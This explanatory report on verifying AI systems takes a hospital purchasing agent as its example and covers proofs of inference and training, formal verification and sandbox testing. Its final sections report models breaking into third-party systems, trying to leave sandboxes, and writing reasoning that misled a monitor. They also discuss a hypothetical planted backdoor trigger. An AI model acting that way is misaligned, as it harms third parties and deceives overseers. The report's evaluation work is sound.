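Computers normally round numbers after each operation when they run a model, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Solberg notes that the order can change with the software and with how many requests the processor handles at once, and that a single changed word changes all the words after it. Sable's proof therefore covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve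 that version. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had the same top choice for the next token (a word or part of one) as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the loss may be tolerable. But the inspector should test the whole-number version, since that is what the proof covers.

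The time needed to prove which model produced an output has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic partners released in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The startup Attestable published results for a 31-billion-parameter model in August.

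| System | Model | Proving speed on one processor | Size of a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 110 tokens per second | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | about 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 tokens per second | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 4 to 8 MiB | under 1 second |

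The three teams used different hardware and request lengths, so their speeds can't be compared directly. In August, noze also found that Attestable had not named its proof system, so outsiders can't analyse its security.

Generating a proof still takes far more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead for FlashProve was about 72 times the usual processor time, and 94 times at the heaviest load. For Sable, the overhead was 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

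The hospital could afford this by asking for proofs of a random sample of replies after receiving them. If the vendor had used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those requests. The 100 proofs would cost $6.40 at Sable's price, though proofs for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost more.

Proof systems differ in how much of a model's reply they cover. Solberg, whose Sable competes with FlashProve, writes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser criterion, but a reply the provider cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits open models.

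FlashProve's developers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

None of this covers the scaffold. A valid proof could show that the committed model requested a $12,000 payment, but not whether the payment code stopped it.

### Proofs that weights came from a declared training run

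An inspector who has read the training code may also want to know whether it produced these weights. The best-known method is Proof-of-Learning, in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals along with the data used in between. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and compares the results. *PoLO* (2025) writes the condition as

‖Wₜ₊₁ − Θ(Wₜ, Bₜ)‖ ≤ ε,

where Wₜ is the saved weights at step t, Bₜ the data for that step, and Θ the training procedure. The tolerance ε is there because an honest rerun on another machine gives slightly different numbers.

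The tolerance also makes some cheating possible. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work in which an adversary constructed logs that passed the check with less computation than honest training. Cheating is also easier to miss when the verifier checks only a sample of the steps. If it reruns 1% of them, it will miss a single forged step 99% of the time, although it would miss all of 500 forged steps less than 1% of the time.

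In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduced the computing resources needed for such checks. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update, chains the records together so that nobody can alter one later, and replays a few randomly chosen updates. They tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. A verifier can also check whether a particular piece of data was in the training set, but needs access to the model and its training data to establish that it was not. The fast version relies on an obfuscated program to sign the records, and assumes that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour. That assumption is the weakest part of the design, because the trainer has the program on its own computers.

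Zero-knowledge proofs of training need no such program, but they are slow. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proved a limited form of fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion parameters. It reports that proving took 122 to 249 seconds, commitments to the data took up to another 554 seconds, and checking took less than four seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but it calculates its times by adding up measurements of single operations on synthetic data. Nobody proved a complete training run at those sizes.

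The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model is too large for any of these. For the largest models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a developer give its full training record to a data centre that both sides trust, which would rerun parts of the training. It also proposes that chips occasionally save a hash of the weights they hold in memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

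### The release of X's feed code

The social network X has tried to earn trust mainly by publishing code. In January 2026 it released the code for its "For You" feed, which chooses the posts each user sees, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The release left out details of the data behind Phoenix, the model that predicts how users will react to a post (heise, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code a "redacted" version in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

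In July Musk promised to publish all of X's code and to invite outsiders to confirm that the live system matched it. By 25 July X had not named an auditor or explained how the check would work, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 13 August release contained much more than the January one. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists Phoenix, the content filters and the working coefficients for users' actions, under which copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like.

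Readers can see from that coefficient what the published system promotes, but they can't tell from the repository whether X's servers use it. SpaceXAI, which published the code, invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with the release. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) argues that releasing only the running weights could lead to fraud and "would not even pin which system was released." The same weights can produce a different feed with other filters, coefficients or user data.

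Tang sees the same problem in language models, where the "Model 4.5" of today and of tomorrow may be different models, and proposes three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each deployed snapshot as part of the model's name, and runs the model so that others can replay its outputs exactly.
2. The developer records its safety tests on attested hardware, with complete transcripts.
3. The developer places the model in escrow and commits to a date or condition for releasing it, so that the public can later check the hash and the transcripts. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs can link outputs to the model.

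This would improve on a bare release, because the developer could no longer quietly substitute another model for the one it tested. Outsiders would still depend on the attestation or the proofs until the escrow opened, which could be long after any harm. The steps also fit a language model better than a feed. To replay someone's feed, an outsider would need that person's history and all the posts X considered, and X can't publish those. X also keeps changing the system. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported one such change after the August release.

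### What breaks the link later

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that an AI system is likely to have changed by the time human assessors finish with it. The purchasing agent's vendor might replace the model without changing its name, or fine-tune it on the hospital's past orders. Either change gives the weights a new hash. Even if fine-tuning alters the weights only slightly, the inspector can't conclude that the agent's behaviour has changed only slightly.

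Other changes leave the weights as they were. If the vendor adds "prefer suppliers the hospital already knows" to the instructions, the agent may buy from different companies. A new tool for issuing refunds may give the agent another way to access the bank account. If the agent keeps notes from one order to the next, the notes change every day, so no fixed hash can cover them. The inspector can only approve the code that reads and writes the notes, and test how far bad notes could mislead the agent.

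A new processor can also change the agent's replies even when every hash matches, because it may add numbers in a different order. An inspector who repeats old trial orders and gets a few different replies can't tell from the replies alone whether the vendor has changed the model. Attestation can confirm which weights are loaded. The vendor can also fix the order of the calculations so that the same input always gives the same output, or the inspector can use a statistical check such as TOPLOC, which Solberg describes. TOPLOC compares features of the model's activations and allows for small differences, but the inspector needs a copy of the model to use it.

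### What the hospital should receive

Before any change takes effect, the vendor should send a signed list of hashes for the weights, inference code, scaffold, instructions, permission settings, tools and dependencies, marking what differs from the last approved version. After installation, the hospital should get a fresh attestation that matches the list. It may need more than this, depending on the change.

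| What changed | What the vendor should also send | What the inspector should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Payment code | The new source and build procedure | The reading of that code, and the build |
| Instructions | The full old and new text | Trial orders, including ones that tempt the agent to break a rule |
| Tools or permissions | The new code and every account it can reach | The search for routes to the bank key |
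| Weights, including fine-tuning or coarser rounding | An account of the training or conversion, and access to the new model | All tests of the model |
| Processor or inference software | The new settings, and old trial orders rerun on the new machine | A comparison of the old and new decisions |

If the vendor rents its model, it needs the hash and the attestation, or proofs of inference, from the model's developer. A contract that names only the model doesn't give the hospital any of these.

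The hospital can also enforce the arrangement directly by keeping the bank key on its own server and releasing it only to a machine whose attestation matches the approved list. An unannounced update would then stop payments until someone checked it.

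## What can be proved about a neural network?

Suppose the hospital knows exactly which weights its agent runs on. An inspector could then try to prove something about those weights that holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. If the network computes a function f, the task is to show that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where X is the set of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. Researchers call a program that attempts this a verifier. It ends with a proof, with a counterexample (an x in X whose output lies outside Y), or with no answer because it ran out of time.

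Much of the research concerns small changes to images. The input set X contains every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the output set Y contains the outputs that give the correct label the highest score. A proof covers infinitely many pictures, but all of them are close to one photograph. X can be wider when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu, a family of small networks used to choose turns that help aircraft avoid collisions, takes only five numbers as input, so X can cover a range of encounters.

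### Interval bounds and splitting

The simplest method is to work out the smallest and largest value that each unit of the network can take, one layer at a time. The most common unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two of them,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from 0 to 1,

and suppose the inspector wants to prove that f(x) is never negative. The first unit lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. The calculation therefore gives a range of −0.5 to 1, which leaves the question open. The true range is 0 to 0.5, because f(x) equals x up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that. The interval is too wide because the calculation forgets that both units read the same x. To reach −0.5, x would have to be 0 for the first unit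 and 1 for the second.

The verifier can now split the range at 0.5, where the second unit switches on. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first unit lies between 0 and 0.5 and the second is 0, so f(x) lies between 0 and 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 1, the first unit lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so f(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound is 0 in both halves, which proves that f(x) ≥ 0 across the whole range.

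These bounds still don't prove that f(x) ≤ 0.5. Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens them, but with pieces of width w the upper bound is 0.5 + w, which is always above 0.5. Better verifiers keep x in the calculation and bound each unit by straight lines. Over the whole range, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least x − 0.5 and at most x/2, while ReLU(x) is simply x. So f(x) is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This gives the exact range without splitting. In larger networks the straight-line bounds are also looser than the true range, and the verifier has to split again.

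### Why the cases multiply

If a unit could be either on or off within X, the verifier may have to consider both cases. Once it has fixed the state of every unit, the network is a linear function and the question is easy to answer. But ten undecided units give 1,024 combinations, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many units never change state within X, and a good bound often settles thousands of combinations at once.

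No known method avoids this growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a fast method for finding solutions would also solve every other problem in a huge class that includes many logic puzzles. One can see why by turning a puzzle into a network. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false. The expression

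1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is true, and 0 if it is false. With one such unit for each clause, and others that reject inputs which are neither 0 nor 1, a network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and many networks that people want to verify are easier.

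### The 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in a yearly contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools entered. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, mostly with time limits between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Claude Code, solved 92%.

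| Networks | Parameters | What the verifier had to show | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Acceptable advice over ranges of aircraft positions | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The same class for a whole region around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label after small changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 100% |
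| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The same label after small changes to all pixels | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same label after small changes to all pixels | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label after small changes to all pixels | 200 | 100% (next best 61.5%) |

A problem counts as solved when the tool finds the answer, even if the answer is that the network fails. For the sentence classifiers, 662 of the 1,080 answers were counterexamples.

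Verifiers have improved a great deal. Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days to solve, and runs on others never finished, but three tools now solve each of the 186 within 116 seconds. Four tools also solved all 100 of the contest's logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

A network with fewer parameters is not necessarily easier to verify. The transformers in the table are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, and their designers kept them to two or three layers, yet most tools struggled with them. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply activations together, and the products are harder to bound than a ReLU. One tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 problems. But the designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed, and ACT lost points for ten incorrect answers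 on other problems. The next best result, α,β-CROWN's 61.5%, is probably a more reliable indication of what verifiers can do with transformers.

Verifiers have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked as incorrect or unsupported, and even the winner had one. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary of Y may not hold when the network runs.

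Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, one network in the contest labels 83.5% of pictures correctly. For 66.0% of pictures, its label is correct and provably stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and its label is both correct and provably stable for 35.5%. Networks trained in the ordinary way label more than 95% correctly, but without any proof that their labels are stable.

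### Language models

The hospital's model has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16. Deciding what X should be is also much harder. If X is every text of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it contains about 10⁴⁷ texts, and a real quotation is much longer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text in X. A verifier that can read the weights can treat many inputs together, but only if X has some structure it can use.

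Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, built such a set from synonyms. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each word, they took the smallest region that encloses the lists for that word and all its synonyms, then combined these regions across the sentence. No verifier can yet follow such a set through a whole language model, so they worked on one layer at a time, using regions built from activations they had recorded at that layer. Their proofs therefore don't connect the model's input to its output. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise proved bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on five samples of text.

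A better verifier might mostly find counterexamples. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases. Current models' predictions probably change less often, but a proof requires the prediction to stay the same for every synonym.

One alternative is to build the model so that a small change in its input can only cause a small change in its output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would reduce the model's ability too much, because it could no longer focus sharply on one word. The guarantee also weakens with depth. If each of 80 layers could at most double a difference, the whole model would only be guaranteed to multiply it by at most 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, which is too large a bound to be useful.

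### Compact proofs

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to write a much shorter proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this idea on small transformers that output the largest of a few input numbers.

Suppose a network is meant to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. An inspector could run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and count the correct answers. But if a researcher has found that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, the inspector can check these two steps separately. The inspector checks whether the larger number gets more attention in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs, and whether copying gives the right output for each of the 64 numbers. The inspector then works out how much the other three numbers could interfere at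 worst. Together these checks give a minimum accuracy for the network with far less computation than running every input.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it will be low. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that better explanations give shorter proofs and tighter bounds, so the tightness of the bound can also serve as a test of the explanation.

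The method has not been applied to anything close to a real language model. Gross and colleagues used one-layer networks that contained only attention and did a toy task. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, the small residual values in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose there are 4,096 of these values, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.64. A proof must allow for the case where they all have the same sign, which gives about 41. These allowances grow with every step of the calculation. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate the typical error instead of the worst one, which would give strong evidence but not a proof.

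### Proofs about ordinary code

Ordinary programs are easier to prove things about than neural networks because programmers write them in parts that each have a purpose. For example, a proof about a loop that reads a file one byte at a time might use the rule "the current position is never past the end of the file" and show that each pass through the loop keeps it true. This short argument covers files of any length. Nobody knows of comparable rules for the weights of a language model.

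Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The effort required fell sharply in 2026, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs cover 239 of the entry points that those tests use. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years,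 and in some cases had to fix them before the proof could succeed.

Nobody will read all the proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small, carefully verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. A proof that passes the checker is valid whoever wrote it, which is a big advantage over an AI's code review.

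The inspector still has to trust the specification and the description of the machine. Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs in a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V processors, which are less common than x86 processors. A week later the security firm Zellic published a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Both projects prove properties of the machine code itself, so a compromised compiler of the kind Thompson described could not undermine the result.

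The specification is a harder problem. An image-opening library that always returned a blank image would never crash, so it would satisfy Anthropic's property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case closer to the hospital's scaffold. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked a Claude model to formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that it doesn't prove the toolkit correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing that someone has "formally verified" a system, because people mean such different things by it.

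### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from code to the effects of AI on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

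Proof is attractive because testing can't provide as much assurance. Sifakis puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and says that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. Showing such a rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one machine.

In a small version for the hospital, the world model might assume that staff use at most 400 boxes of gloves a day and that suppliers deliver within five days. The specification might require that the hospital never runs out. If the scaffold ensures that a large enough order goes out whenever the stock falls to 2,500 boxes, staff use at most 2,000 before the delivery arrives, and at least 500 remain. In a pandemic, however, staff use far more gloves and suppliers deliver later than the world model assumes, so the hospital runs out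 even though the proof is valid.

Critics think this problem is much worse for most of what people want from AI. Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can at best apply to rough approximations of it. Wing had already written that the verification of AI systems "will be limited to what can be formalized", and that some desirable properties, such as ethics, may never be formalized. Wing also noticed a circularity in verifying a model on data it hasn't seen, which requires assumptions about that data that may be the same ones used to build the model.

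Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value, particularly if the AI does a narrow job. Wing suggests starting with one that is simple enough for people to check by hand and improving it as counterexamples appear. Supporters also say that AI could write detailed world models for people to audit. A world model can include a wide margin for uncertainty, while a separate program checks for signs that the model is wrong. At the hospital, that program would alert a manager on the first day that staff used more than 400 boxes.

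The first and last replies seem right for systems that act through a few well-defined channels, such as payments or valves. The second is weaker. AI made proofs easier to produce because a checker can reject bad ones automatically, but no such checker exists for world models, so people have to compare them with the world. None of the replies helps much with an AI that gives advice, since the specification would have to define which effects on a reader's beliefs are harmful.

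### The purchasing agent's claims

The payment limit is well suited to proof. The specification could be that for every order, the total sent to the bank is at most $10,000 unless a manager has approved the order. The proof assumes the model could make any request, so it doesn't have to analyze the model's 70 billion weights. It shows that if the total is within the limit before a payment, it is still within the limit afterwards.

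An attempt to prove that the payment code shown earlier meets its specification would fail at first, but the failure would be useful because it would reveal the flaw with negative amounts. If the model requests a payment of −$5,000, which the bank ignores but the program records, it can then request $15,000, and the recorded total will be exactly $10,000. The attempt would also expose the gap with simultaneous payments if the specification covers them. It wouldn't reveal the loophole of a second order for the same goods unless someone has defined "the same goods".

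The inspector cannot prove the agent's error rate, because that would require an exact definition of a mistake, a mathematical description of the orders the hospital will place, and a verifier that can handle the whole model. A demonstration is enough to prove that the agent can place a correct order. The claim about the model's identity depends on hashes, attestation and cryptographic proofs of the model's outputs.

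A rule against the hidden preference can be partly written down. One could require that if two suppliers swap names and nothing else in their quotations changes, the agent switches its choice to the other supplier. No current verifier could prove this for a 70-billion-parameter model. It may also be the wrong requirement, since a good buyer might avoid a supplier with a record of late deliveries.

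The hospital could instead ask the vendor to change the scaffold so that it replaces suppliers' names with random codes and passes on only the price, quantity, product grade and delivery date. An inspector could then prove from ordinary code that the names never reach the model. The agent might still recognise a favoured supplier by some pattern in its offers, such as prices that always end in 7, and the proof would not rule that out.

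## What can tests in a sandbox show?

An inspector can estimate how often the purchasing agent makes mistakes by giving the agent trial orders and counting the errors, though nobody can prove the error rate. Errors with real money could be expensive, so the inspector runs the trials in a sandbox.

### Building the sandbox

The inspector starts by installing the agent, with the same weights, scaffold and permissions that the hospital will use, on machines that can't reach the internet or the hospital's network. The inspector then replaces each of the agent's tools with a stand-in. A dummy bank records payments without moving any money, the catalogue search runs on saved copies of suppliers' catalogues, and the stock database holds invented figures. A script or another language model answers the agent's emails, playing the part of, for example, a supplier that has run out of gloves or a manager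 who has to approve a $12,000 order. Finally, the inspector gives the agent a task, such as restocking a ward, and lets it work until it finishes or runs out of time.

During the run, a separate machine logs every message, tool request and payment, along with any reasoning the model writes before it acts. The inspector then has to grade this record, which researchers call a transcript. A few lines of code can check the dummy bank's records for payments above the limit. It is harder to judge whether the agent chose a good substitute for an out-of-stock syringe. With thousands of transcripts, the inspector will probably need a model to do most of the grading.

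The model under test can mislead such a grader with its explanations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A monitoring model that read this reasoning flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool requests and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The hospital's inspector should therefore grade from the dummy bank's records wherever possible.

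Complete isolation is often impractical because some tasks need outside material. OpenAI describes a typical compromise in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026). Each test ran in its own container, a walled-off environment with a command line, a browser and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connection separately. Agents that needed software packages got them from an internal service instead of public websites. Some tests also allowed limited browsing. Every such service makes the test more useful but gives the agent another possible way out.

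### Capability, tendency and elicitation

Capability tests measure what a system can do, such as whether the one at the hospital can read a badly scanned quotation. Tendency tests measure what a system does when it has a choice, such as whether it splits a large order to avoid waiting for a manager.

Both need elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do or tends to do. For capability, this involves giving the model clear instructions, the right tools, enough time and several attempts, and sometimes fine-tuning it on similar tasks. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the model. Companies also switch off some safeguards. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that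 the company's models also ran without such filters, though they kept their safety training. The results therefore describe the underlying model, which may be more dangerous than the product customers use.

For tendency, elicitation means searching for situations that bring out the behaviour. The inspector might give the purchasing agent an impossible deadline, or have a supplier offer it a "loyalty bonus". The inspector also has to make sure that a model that behaves well was able to misbehave. For this reason, Anthropic made the hacking steps easy in a simulation based on the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. The second result makes the first more convincing because it shows that the test can detect the behaviour.

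### Automated auditors

Writing such scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers have automated much of the work. Anthropic uses an auditing scaffold to test every new model, and has released a simpler version called Petri. The tester describes what to look for. An auditing model then invents a situation, simulates the users and tools, and adapts each message to what the tested model just did. Another model grades the transcript. For the purchasing agent, an inspector could instruct the auditing model to look for favouritism and run hundreds of negotiations overnight with different prices, names and shortages.

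After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic used its auditor to build three kinds of scenario. One was the Hugging Face simulation. Another was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. The third was an ordinary programming task that the model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person.

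| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank differently in the hacking exercise and the programming task, so a single score for "recklessness" would hide important differences. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but caused severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises, while Sonnet 4.6 was the worst in one scenario and about average in the other.

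These percentages don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic expects them to be higher than a fixed set of scenarios would give, because the auditor keeps looking for ways to make the model misbehave. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. The percentages are more useful for comparing models, although Anthropic warns that details of the auditor can also affect the ranking.

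### How many clean orders are enough?

To estimate a rate in ordinary use, the inspector needs a random sample of ordinary tasks. Suppose the agent completes n trial orders without an error. If its true error rate is p and the orders are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the inspector rules out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

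(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 error-free orders to support the claim that the agent errs in fewer than one order in a thousand.

This means that an agent which doesn't meet the claim would produce 3,000 clean orders at most 5% of the time, not that an agent with 3,000 clean orders has a 95% chance of meeting the claim. To calculate that chance, the inspector also needs a starting estimate and Bayes' rule. In the earlier example with two possible error rates, 100 clean orders raised the hospital's confidence in the lower rate only from 80% to 82%. A run of 3,000 would raise it to 99.7%.

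A trial that allows no errors will also reject many good agents. An agent that errs on average once in 2,000 orders meets the claim easily, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 orders without a mistake. The inspector can make the trial fairer by running it longer and allowing a few errors, while keeping the same 95% bound.

| Errors allowed | Orders needed | Chance that an agent with one error in 2,000 passes |
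|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |

The inspector has to choose the row before the trial starts. An inspector who extended the trial after each error until the results were good enough would pass bad agents more than 5% of the time.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats each order as an independent trial. Suppose the inspector writes 300 different scenarios and runs each one ten times. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the 3,000 runs contain no more information than 300, and the upper bound is one error in 100. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

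n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 545. The same problem affects published tests. Anthropic measured one kind of faulty reasoning with 60 runs per model, made up of 12 scenarios that it ran five times each. With the same correlation, those would be worth about 20 independent runs.

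The bound also covers only the kinds of order in the sample, so a trial without shortages gives no information about how the agent handles shortages. And it holds only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the trial. The agent might behave differently if the vendor updates it, if its stored notes build up over months, or if it can recognise a test.

### A trigger in one order in 100,000

Even when every assumption holds, a clean trial can miss a rare but serious problem. Suppose someone has trained the agent to choose a particular supplier whenever a certain supplier code appears, and the code appears in one order in 100,000. The chance that 3,000 random orders include it at least once is

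1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

The inspector would therefore have a 97% chance of never seeing the code. The inspector would need about 300,000 orders to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a grader would still have to notice that one choice of supplier was wrong.

The vendor's claim about the error rate could still be true, since a fault in one order in 100,000 is well below one in a thousand, but the claim that the agent has no hidden preference would be false. The past frequency of the code is also a poor guide to the harm it could do, because whoever planted the trigger can start putting the code on every quotation once the inspector has left.

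Something similar happened in Anthropic's own tests, although nobody had planted anything. When Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, it found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

### What one failure can show

A single $12,000 payment without approval would refute the claim that the agent cannot make such a payment, even if it had already handled thousands of orders correctly. One failure is much less decisive against a claim about how often the agent fails, because even a good agent will make a mistake eventually.

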